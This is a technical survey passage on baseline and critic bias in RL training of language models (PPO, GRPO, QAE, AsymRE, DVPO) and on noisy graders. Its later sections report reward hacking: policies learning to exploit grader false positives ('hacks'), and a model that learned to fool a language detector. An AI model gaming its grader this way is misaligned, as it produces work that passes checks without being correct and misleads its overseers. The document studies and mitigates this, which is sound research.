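Like PPO, DVPO updates the policy using only the mean of the critic's predictions, so a bias in either method's critic can affect the policy only through the advantages. A constant error in the baseline doesn't change the average update when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. Small batches, clipping, reused data and bootstrapping keep the error from canceling completely. The direction of the remaining error influences how quickly the policy settles on a few responses.

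### Why a constant error cancels

Suppose the critic's estimate for a state is too high by $c$, so every advantage there is too low by $c$. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model samples token $a$ with advantage $A$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of token $i$ by $\eta A\,(\mathbb 1(i=a) - \pi(i))$. Averaged over a batch, the error contributes

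$$-\eta c\,\big(f(i) - \pi(i)\big),$$

where $f(i)$ is the fraction of the samples in which the model chose token $i$. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, derive the equivalent expression for the average update under any sampling rule. Fresh samples from the policy contain each token in proportion to its probability on average, so $f(i) = \pi(i)$ and the error cancels.

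In a single batch, the tokens' sample frequencies rarely match their probabilities exactly. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the baseline is too high by 0.2, and a batch of ten samples contains the tokens eight, two and zero times. With learning rate $\eta$, the baseline error lowers the first logit by $0.02\eta$ and raises the third by $0.02\eta$, so the unsampled third token becomes more likely. A baseline that is too low by 0.2 has the opposite effect. These effects would average out over many batches from a fixed policy, but each update changes the policy that produces the next batch.

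### Clipping, truncated sampling and reused data

PPO usually makes several updates from one batch, and after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that produced the data. PPO also clips its updates, so it stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, often 20%, and stops lowering it once it has shrunk by that fraction. Clipping a token's update also removes the part due to the baseline error, so the baseline errors in the remaining updates need not cancel.

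A baseline that is too high enlarges the negative advantages and shrinks the positive ones, which affects how often each clipping limit applies. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, show that clipping negative-advantage updates raises entropy (a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability), while clipping positive-advantage updates lowers entropy.

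Many systems also sample from a truncated version of the policy, which drops unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. If the sampler drops the third token in the example, it draws the other two with probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.22. The fractions $f$ then differ from $\pi$ in the same direction in almost every batch. A baseline that is too high keeps raising the logit of the dropped token, which never appears in the data, and a baseline that is too low keeps lowering it.

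Wang and colleagues prove that if the sampler favours likely tokens more than the policy does, a baseline that is too low reduces entropy and one that is too high increases it. Both effects reverse if the sampler favours likely tokens less than the policy does.

An update can behave as if the baseline were too high even when the baseline is exactly the average reward of a group of responses. This happens when the loss gives each token equal weight and the wrong answers are longer. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong answer has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5. The advantages average zero per response but −0.25 per token.

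Wang and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, where about 30% of responses reached the length limit without an answer. Counting these responses as failures made the average advantage per token negative, and entropy rose. Leaving them out of the loss, but still counting them as zeros in the baseline, made the average advantage positive, and entropy fell. With untruncated sampling, the two rules produced indistinguishable runs. Four clipped updates per batch produced seven times as much drift as one.

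In a 9-billion-parameter model with truncated sampling, a baseline that made the average advantage per token zero gave held-out accuracy 8.2 points higher after ten steps than the uncorrected rule did. With untruncated sampling, the correction made no difference. In 100-step runs of the smaller model, it only delayed a runaway rise in entropy. Failed responses tended to pass through states where the model was less confident and truncation removed more probability, so some drift remained even with a zero average.

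### A constant error with bootstrapping

A constant error behaves differently when $\lambda$ is below 1. Suppose the critic's estimate is too high by $c$ at every state and $\gamma = 1$. In each one-step surprise, the errors in the two value estimates cancel. The exception is the final step, because the value after the end of a response is 0 by definition. The final surprise is therefore too low by $c$, and GAE passes this error back with a weight of $\lambda$ per step. The advantage $k$ steps before the final one changes by

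$$-c\,\lambda^k.$$

The table gives the change for $c = 0.2$. The last column is for 1,000-token responses, after the common step of subtracting the batch's mean advantage.

| Steps before the final token | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.95$, minus batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.196 |
| 10 | −0.200 | −0.120 | −0.116 |
| 50 | −0.200 | −0.015 | −0.011 |
| 100 | −0.200 | −0.001 | +0.003 |

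At $\lambda = 0.95$, the error pushes the last tokens down but hardly affects those 100 steps earlier. Subtracting the batch mean removes the error at $\lambda = 1$, because every token has the same shift. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the mean shift is only −0.004, so the subtraction leaves nearly all of the error on the last tokens and gives tokens more than about 76 steps from the end a small positive error.

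If every response had the same length, the shift would still cancel on average because it would be the same for every token at a given position. But the choice of token also determines when the response ends, so the shift can differ between tokens. Suppose the policy can end its answer now or write 20 more tokens. Ending now changes the advantage by −0.2, while continuing changes it by $-0.2 \times 0.95^{20} \approx -0.07$. A critic that is too high therefore biases the policy toward longer responses, and one that is too low biases it toward shorter ones.

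By the same calculation, underestimates favour stopping even when their size varies along the answer. This may have contributed to the collapse in answer length that Yuan and colleagues observed when the critic's initial estimates were too low, though they attribute it to the larger advantages of early tokens. Their remedy keeps $\lambda$ below 1 for the policy, so any error left in the critic can still affect length in this way.

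### Early commitment

Even when a baseline error cancels on average, it can change where training ends up. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrate this with bandit problems, whose options are called arms. They use the natural policy gradient, which rescales updates so that sampling action $a$ raises its logit by

$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ is the baseline. If $b$ is below the reward of a bad action, sampling that action makes it more likely. The policy then samples it more often, which makes it more likely still. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most sampled actions less likely, so the policy keeps trying others.

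In their simplest example, one arm always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the baseline is −1, so each pull of the worse arm has an advantage of +1. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of trials that got stuck on the worse arm rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. They prove that with any fixed negative baseline, the policy may pull the worse arm forever. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because pulling either arm then makes the better arm more likely.

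Chung and colleagues tested whether low baselines affect learning only by making the updates noisier. They computed the baseline $b^*$ that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so $b^* - 0.5$ and $b^* + 0.5$ give the same variance. They compared these baselines on three arms that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy with a probability of 0.6% on the best arm and 88% on the worst.

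With the lower baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some of the 15 runs settled on the arm that paid 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best arm, though sometimes more slowly. The minimum-variance baseline also failed in some runs. It can fall below 0.7, and then every pull of the 0.7 arm makes the policy more likely to choose that arm again. Chung and colleagues prove that a baseline between 0.7 and 1 always leads to the best arm in this problem, despite its higher variance.

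A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms, where the nearer goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest gave 1. Lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster, and with the lowest one the policy never learned to reach any goal. Policies trained with higher baselines got more reward but did not fully converge to the best route.

The effect was weaker with the ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what language-model training uses. For the two-armed problem, Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient eventually finds the better arm with any fixed baseline, although it can take a very long time. In one four-rooms test with the ordinary gradient, a high baseline raised entropy but lowered returns. Very high baselines also increase the variance. Effects were strongest when the policy started out strongly preferring bad actions and the step size was large.

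### How fast is too fast?

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) measures a policy's commitment to an action with a committal rate. Suppose the policy samples the same action $a$ at every step. The committal rate is the largest power $\kappa$ for which the total probability of all other actions, $1 - \pi_t(a)$, shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^\kappa$.

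The boundary is at $\kappa = 1$. If the other actions have a total probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, the chance of avoiding them all for $n$ steps is

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

which goes to zero. The policy is therefore certain to try something else eventually. If their total probability is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the chance of avoiding them falls only to one half, so the policy may repeat the same action forever.

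With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural policy gradient raises an action's logit by about the same amount each time the action is repeated. The probability of every other action then falls exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite. Using the exact value function as the baseline reduces the rate to 1. As the repeated action's probability approaches 1, the value approaches that action's reward, so the advantage approaches zero and the logit grows only logarithmically.

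Mei and colleagues prove that, with this baseline, the method reaches the best action with probability 1 under suitable step sizes. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the difference. Convergence can still be slow. In one simulation with very noisy rewards, a policy that started with a probability of 0.88 on an action worth 0.95 took about 8 million updates to switch to one worth 0.97.

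The proof assumes an exact baseline. If the baseline is always too low by $c$, the repeated action's advantage approaches $c$ instead of zero. Its logit then grows steadily again, and the committal rate returns to infinity. If the baseline is always too high by $c$, the advantage becomes negative once the action is nearly certain, even for the best action. The policy then cannot settle permanently, which fits the incomplete convergence in the four rooms. Under this algorithm, even a small constant bias can have a large effect over a long run.

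### A quantile baseline for language models

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, change the baseline deliberately in language-model training. Their method, QAE, samples a group of answers to each prompt, as GRPO does, but subtracts a quantile of the rewards at level $K$ instead of their mean. For 0/1 rewards and a group success rate of $p$, the baseline is

$$b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le 1-K, \\ 1 & \text{if } p > 1-K. \end{cases}$$

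At the usual setting of $K = 0.4$, the threshold is a success rate of 0.6. On harder prompts the baseline is 0, so correct answers have positive advantages and wrong ones have zero advantage. On easier prompts the baseline is 1, so wrong answers have negative advantages and correct ones have zero advantage. This baseline is the most conservative possible estimate of the value on hard prompts and the most optimistic possible on easy ones.

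Suppose two of eight answers to a prompt are correct. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. QAE gives correct answers +2.31 and wrong ones 0. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero.

A larger $K$ selects the high baseline for more prompts. At $K = 0.8$, entropy rose, answers became longer and accuracy stopped improving early. At $K = 0.2$, entropy stayed low and training was stable, but accuracy improved little. As in the bandit experiments, the higher baseline kept the policy more varied, but more variety did not always improve accuracy.

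The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, with its usual baseline and with QAE at $K = 0.4$. Clip-Higher is part of DAPO, a GRPO variant, and allows larger increases in a token's probability. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrict updates to selected tokens to preserve entropy, and GSPO works with whole responses instead of tokens. The first three rows are for an 8-billion-parameter model and the last is for a 30-billion-parameter model.

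| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher | 39.69 → 48.23 | 32.71 → 34.90 | 92.11 → 92.97 |
| Clip-Cov | 42.40 → 46.04 | 33.02 → 37.40 | 87.42 → 90.23 |
| KL-Cov | 44.90 → 44.69 | 33.33 → 33.44 | 86.02 → 87.97 |
| GSPO | 43.75 → 47.50 | 31.15 → 32.50 | 90.00 → 89.38 |

QAE improved ten of the twelve scores. The largest gain, 8.54 points, equals about two and a half of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. In that comparison, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts barely changed, from 71.23% to 71.63%. QAE therefore made correct answers more frequent but did little to expand the range of problems the model could solve.

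Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that raising the baseline always increases the one-step change in entropy. They write that change as

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_\pi\big(\log \pi,\ \pi\,(r-b)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and the covariance is over responses sampled from the policy. This formula is incomplete unless the advantages average zero. In an exact softmax update, the logit of a response changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage minus the average advantage. Their formula omits that average. Including it makes $b$ cancel, as in the derivation at the start of this section.

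On a prompt whose success rate is far from the threshold, QAE and GRPO therefore have the same average update on fresh data. The differences in the experiments probably come from clipping, reused data, unequal lengths or the randomness of single batches. Wu and colleagues' ablation suggests that clipping matters. Ignoring wrong answers on hard prompts produced nearly the full benefit when a token's probability could rise by 28% before clipping, but ignoring correct answers on easy prompts mattered more when the limit was 20%.

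QAE also changes which grader errors directly affect an update. On a hard prompt, a false negative has an advantage of zero, so it does not directly make a correct answer less likely, but a false positive still reinforces a wrong answer. On an easy prompt, a false positive has no direct effect, but a false negative makes a correct answer less likely. The experiments checked answers automatically and did not add errors to the checks.

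### A lower baseline for old data

Old data can reverse the effect of a low baseline. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple method, AsymRE, that trains on responses from another policy $\mu$ without correcting for the difference. Its average update is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y) - V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

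where $y$ is a complete response and $V$ is a baseline that the designer chooses. With 0/1 rewards, $V = 0$ imitates the correct responses and ignores the wrong ones, while $V = 1$ learns only from the wrong ones. Arnal and colleagues argue that the failures of another policy are less useful because the current policy may never produce them.

They calculate where the update leads when $\mu$ is fixed and the policy can assign any probability to each response. If $V$ is below the average reward of the data, $V^\mu$, the final policy is

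$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)(r(y)-V) - \tau\big)}{V^\mu - V},$$

where $\tau$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the old policy gives a wrong answer half the time, one correct answer 30% of the time and another correct answer 20% of the time, so $V^\mu = 0.5$.

| Baseline $V$ | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% |
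| 0.45 | 100% | 0% |

All three baselines eliminate the wrong answer, but the highest also eliminates a correct one. In general, a higher baseline leaves fewer responses with nonzero probability, and once $V$ reaches $V^\mu$ usually only one remains. Losing responses may not matter on a single prompt with a perfect grader. It matters more when rewards differ, because the remaining response may not be the best, and in language models, because learning on one prompt affects others.

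The formula for the baseline error explains the reversal. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\eta\delta\,(f(i) - \pi(i))$ to each logit, which pulls the policy towards its data. When the policy generates its own data, $f$ changes with $\pi$, so the pull can reinforce whatever was sampled too often by chance. Older data stay fixed, so the pull preserves the variety in them. The rule from Wang and colleagues is consistent with this, provided that the older policy favours likely tokens less than the current one.

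Arnal and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. They replaced the policy that generated the data only once every 250 steps. The reward was +1 or −1, and the baseline was the mean reward of eight answers plus a constant. With a constant of 0, all seven runs eventually collapsed. A constant of −0.1 (equivalent to −0.05 for rewards of 0 and 1) worked best, keeping training stable with a baseline slightly below the mean. Positive constants caused a faster collapse, and more negative ones slowed learning.

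These runs used no clipping, no correction for old data and no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so they do not show that ordinary PPO needs the same shift. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* stabilises training by applying a different asymmetry to importance sampling, which reweights old samples to account for changes in the policy.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later compared AsymRE with GRPO, training both on old data, and found mixed results. AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE scored higher on four benchmarks, including MATH500 (79.2% versus 70.2%), but lower on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

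### From a lower baseline to a worst-case reward

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that the extra pull towards the data is an imitation term. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that this term can act as pessimism, which in offline learning means guarding against actions that the data do not cover.

Their result requires a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures the distance between the two policies, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each response then has an adjusted return,

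$$R_\beta(y) = R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Under the optimal policy, the adjusted return is the same for every response. Suppose a right answer has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then gives the right answer 73.1% of the time. The adjusted returns are $1 - \log(0.731/0.5) = 0.62$ and $0 - \log(0.269/0.5) = 0.62$. With the group mean as the baseline, both advantages are zero, so even old data do not push the policy away from the optimum. Without the penalty, the advantages would not both be zero.

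Following the group-mean update is equivalent to reducing the variance of the adjusted returns in the data. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds the imitation term, so the full method minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\operatorname{Var}_\mu\big(R_\beta(y)\big) - \delta\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Each policy $\pi$ implies a reward under which it is optimal, $R_\pi(y) = \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, plus any constant for the prompt. The variance term measures how badly this implied reward fits the recorded rewards. The imitation term measures, up to scale and a constant, how much the best policy could improve on the data if the implied reward were true. Minimising this term therefore favours reward models under which little improvement over the data is possible.

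Choosing a policy by this objective is thus equivalent to choosing a reward model $R'$ that minimises the best achievable improvement, plus a penalty for misfit. Under suitable conditions, a minimax theorem allows the two choices to change places:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R'}\ \Big\{\text{improvement of } \pi \text{ over the data under } R' \;+\; w\operatorname{Var}_\mu(R - R')\Big\}.$$

The improvement includes the KL penalty, and $w$ is inversely proportional to $\delta$. The policy maximises its result against the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well. The data only weakly constrain the rewards of responses they rarely contain, so the least favourable reward can be low for these responses. The policy therefore gains little by moving towards them.

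Shifting the baseline weakens the requirement on the data. With the ordinary group mean, Cao and colleagues' guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the method might choose. With the shifted baseline, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if they cover others badly. The gap between the two policies' performance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts.

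The shift in the theorem also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses per prompt, the paper's formula gives $\delta \approx 0.0044$, much smaller than the shift in Arnal and colleagues' experiments. The theorem supports the idea of a lower baseline but does not directly explain their results, because those experiments had no KL penalty.

The proof also assumes that the set of available policies is closed under a form of mixing, which is hard to check for a neural network. More importantly for noisy rewards, the least favourable reward must still fit the recorded rewards. This pessimism therefore does not protect against a systematic grader error that appears many times in the data, and neither does a lower confidence bound.

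### Opposite rules for V and Q

When a policy trains on its own samples, a high $V$ baseline encourages exploration because it makes the policy less likely to repeat what it has just tried, while a low one encourages early commitment. When the data come from an older, more varied policy, a slightly low baseline preserves variety better, and a high one can destroy it.

A $Q$ critic used to rank actions encourages exploration when it overestimates actions the policy has rarely tried. Exploration bonuses produce this kind of overestimate. Overestimating every action equally does not change their ranking, so it does not encourage exploration. A uniform overestimate in a $V$ baseline can affect the policy, but only by pushing it away from recently sampled actions, without indicating which alternatives are promising.

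Any direct effect of DVPO's mean-shift penalty on exploration would therefore come from a higher baseline. The same bias could also reduce variety or lengthen responses when data is reused or $\lambda < 1$. Zhu and colleagues did not separate these possibilities in their experiments.

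## Overfitting to wrong rewards

Wrong rewards can cause both the critic and the policy to overfit. The critic can memorise the noisy returns of particular responses, which makes its predictions worse on new ones. The policy can learn to write whatever a faulty grader rewards, even with a perfect critic, because that critic predicts the grader's rewards, including the undeserved ones.

### How to detect each kind

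A common measure of a critic is its explained variance, $1 - \operatorname{Var}(G - \hat V)/\operatorname{Var}(G)$, where $G$ is the return and $\hat V$ the prediction. A high score can be a sign of memorising. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, a perfect critic predicts 0.2 or 0.8 at the start of an answer and explains 36% of the variance. A critic that has memorised every return explains 100% on its training responses and much less on new ones. Explained variance also ignores any constant error, so it doesn't show whether a critic's predictions are uniformly too high or too low.

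Sampled continuations are a better test, because memorised returns do not help a critic predict new endings. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues did it only at selected points on some of their prompts, and they warn that this misses changes between the points. The test measures how well the critic predicts reward if the training grader scores the continuations, and how well it predicts correctness if a trusted grader does.

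To detect overfitting in the policy, Egashira and colleagues track the average reward from the training grader alongside the average from an exact one. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement where no exact grader exists. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the training reward model's score keeps rising without a matching rise in quality.

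The gap between the two averages helps separate random errors from systematic ones. If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, the training reward is 0.16 too high at a true success rate of 0.2 but only 0.04 too high at 0.8, so the gap shrinks as the policy improves. A gap that grows during training suggests that the policy has found a systematic error.

Evidence that critics memorise returns is mostly indirect. In robot-control experiments, *WCM* (2026) found that a policy's performance in unfamiliar situations rose and then fell. Replacing the critic's predictions with zero improved performance in unfamiliar situations and changed it little in familiar ones. This suggests that the critic contributed to the decline, but zeroing its predictions also changes the advantages in other ways.

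A critic can overfit and still make the flat predictions that Li and colleagues found in language-model critics, although these may look like the opposite of overfitting. For example, a critic that has memorised a successful response predicts 1 at every token.

### Random errors

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics using PPO with a critic and $\lambda = 1$. It flipped the rewards for a random share of questions, so wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, the reward was unrelated to correctness and training failed.

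When 40% of rewards are flipped, $J$ (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.2, so the average advantage shrinks to a fifth of its normal size but keeps the right sign. The critic also had little chance to memorise individual flips. Accuracy levelled off within 150 steps, which used at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so few problems can have appeared often.

The choice of model and test may have helped. Gupta and Joshi describe a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Lv and colleagues' failed run at 50% suggests that random rewards were not enough in their setting.

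In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with GRPO. They flipped all the rewards in a group together and drew new flips each time a problem came up. With clean rewards, the model scored 0.890. The loss stayed within 1 percentage point for flip rates up to 20% and was 2.0 points at 30%. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval at 20% flips runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

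Flipping individual responses did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 with no noise, although the individual-flip result comes from only two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to do less damage, arguing that they would only slow training.

GRPO's normalisation can explain part of the difference. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 with clean rewards. A whole-group flip reverses the sign of every advantage, so at a 10% flip rate the correct answer's average advantage is $0.8 \times 2.65 = 2.12$. If each reward flips independently, false positives often raise the group's mean and standard deviation, and the average falls to about 1.86.

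Random errors can do more than slow training. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments with 30% of rewards flipped, where $J = 0.4$ predicts slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the model's poor tolerance for noise to weak reasoning ability, since it also did badly with clean rewards.

Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training penalises distance from a reference policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy was right half the time, and with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy was right 73.1% of the time. At $J = 0.2$, correct answers earn only 0.2 more than wrong ones on average, so the optimal policy's accuracy falls to 55.0%. At $\beta = 0.01$, it is close to 100% with or without the errors. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, used such a penalty and a fixed training budget, and found that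 random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They left out PPO's clipping, which may explain part of the loss, since restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Wrong labels that match a model's own mistakes are a different problem from random flips, because the policy already tends to give those answers. Zhu and Kang (2026) trained on such labels, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the average loss over five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. DVPO's noisy labels were of this kind, since they came from a majority vote over a model's own answers. Tolerance of random flips is therefore weak evidence about how PPO should perform in DVPO's tests.

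### False positives and false negatives at equal $J$

Two graders with the same $J$ can have different effects. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, as Gupta and Joshi summarise them, the clean run scored 20.8. At $J = 0.3$, the run with mostly false-negative noise scored 16.0 and the run with mostly false-positive noise scored 14.6. The 1.4-point difference is small, but there is a theoretical reason to expect it.

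GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the average difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer is $J/\sigma$. The table compares a grader with $\rho_+ = 0.1$ and $\rho_- = 0.6$ to one with the two rates swapped. Both have $J = 0.3$.

| True success rate | Mostly false negatives | Mostly false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
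| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

False positives do more harm on hard problems, where rewards are rare and each one stands out, and false negatives do more harm on easy problems. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern late in training, when the probability of a wrong answer shrinks as $1/t$ if there are any false negatives and as $1/t^2$ if there are none. The model in the experiments still failed most problems, so its results fit the hard-problem case.

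PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no such division would have an average difference of $J$ in every cell, so any extra harm from random false positives would have to come from something else.

### Systematic errors

The difference between the two kinds of error is much larger when the errors are systematic. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. With an exact grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

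Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did lasting harm. A grader that accepted answers close to the correct number soon accepted nearly every wrong answer. The rewards in a group were then almost all equal, so the policy had little to learn from. Accepting errors on only one side of the correct number produced fewer false positives at the start but worse final results.

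Egashira and colleagues also made graders that accepted any response containing a chosen word. Rewarding one word changed little except how answers began, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Another word was associated with inventing results instead of calculating them, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

To explain the difference, they calculate a pattern's conditional advantage, the average advantage of responses containing the pattern, as measured with the exact grader. If half of all responses are correct but only 30% of those with the pattern are, the conditional advantage is −0.4. Common patterns led to collapse when this value was negative and to plateaus when it was positive. Rare patterns with negative values usually disappeared before they did any harm.

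Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how this kind of error can reinforce itself. They divide accepted responses into correct ones and wrong ones, which they call "hacks". Each update pushes the policy towards both groups in proportion to their shares of accepted responses, so a larger share of hacks produces a stronger push towards more hacks. In simulations, correctness improved when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, improved and then declined when they made up 30%, and declined from the start when they made up 50%.

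A policy does not always learn to exploit false positives. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The policy apparently had not learned to produce more incorrect programs that passed the tests.

### Which tail contains the errors?

DVPO narrows the lower tail of the predicted returns to limit the influence of wrongly withheld rewards (false negatives). It keeps the upper tail wide, even though wrongly given rewards (false positives) fall there and systematic false positives are more dangerous than false negatives.

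The best choice also depends on the grader and the prompt. The table uses the error rates measured earlier for the rule-based checker and the language model grader. It shows the share of 1s given to wrong answers and the share of 0s given to correct ones.

| Grader | True success rate | Undeserved 1s | Undeserved 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.2 | 0% | 3% |
| Rule-based checker | 0.8 | 0% | 29% |
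| Language model grader | 0.2 | 62% | 6% |
| Language model grader | 0.8 | 9% | 49% |

Distrusting low returns makes sense for the rule-based checker, especially on easy prompts. High returns deserve more suspicion with the language model grader on hard prompts, so no fixed asymmetry suits all four combinations of grader and prompt difficulty.

Suppressing high returns also weakens learning from correct answers. Even in the third row, 38% of the rewards are for correct answers, and on a hard prompt these are the successes the policy most needs to learn from. In the DVPO paper, Zhu and colleagues accept that worst-case critics filter out wrongly high rewards by taking the minimum, but argue that this also discards signs of promising responses.

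A conservative critic may not reduce the influence of false positives. At $\lambda = 1$, a lower prediction increases the advantage of undeserved and deserved rewards equally. This shift cancels in the average update, so the incentive to earn undeserved rewards remains. To remove that incentive, the designer has to change the rewards or add information about which ones are wrong.

Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only the grader's feedback can guarantee both fewer hacks and no loss of correct responses. Suppose a grader accepts two responses, A and B, but only one is correct. The training record is the same whichever it is. An update that makes A more likely and B less likely helps if A is correct and does harm if B is. The guarantee would have to hold for every possible pattern of grader errors, so a method may still work well if its designer knows something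 about the likely pattern.

The experiments on asymmetric critics do not show how much this matters in practice. DVPO's tests used a mixture of natural errors and did not separate false positives from false negatives.

### Conservative reward models

Lowering the score wherever the reward model is uncertain can reduce undeserved rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes combining several reward models much as several critics are combined, by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The paper instead proposes a single model that predicts a distribution of rewards, and derives an adjusted score from that distribution. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also uses reward uncertainty in the policy's objective, and estimates that uncertainty with ensembles or prompts.

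Reward-model ensembles affect false positives more directly than conservative critics do, because a lower score reduces the advantage of the suspicious response itself. But they work only if the models make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that different random seeds or even different models do not guarantee this. It cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors, perhaps because they all started from the same language model. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result, in which nine leading language models used as graders provided about as much information as two independent votes.

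Another approach penalises unusual responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) represents each response by a feature vector $h$ and measures how these features vary in responses from the model before reinforcement learning. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the largest plausible overestimate of the reward is

$$\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h},$$

where $B$ limits how wrong the reward model's weights can be. The method subtracts a penalty of this form. A feature value costs more if that feature rarely varied in the original responses, so the penalty can catch a trick that every reward model in an ensemble would accept. It gives less protection against tricks that were already common. It may also discourage correct responses that happen to be unusual.

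A moderately accurate reward model may be good enough for training if its errors are hard to exploit. Lv and colleagues trained policies on open-ended questions using reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. The policy trained with the 85% model had a net win rate of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% model, but the policy trained with the 65% model did much worse.

### Critics that filter noise

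VRPO keeps the noisy rewards and changes the critic. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *VRPO*, add two kinds of regularisation. The first is an information bottleneck. The critic converts each state into a random vector $z$, predicts the return from $z$, and pays a penalty for every bit of information about the text that $z$ carries:

$$-\log q(G \mid z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big).$$

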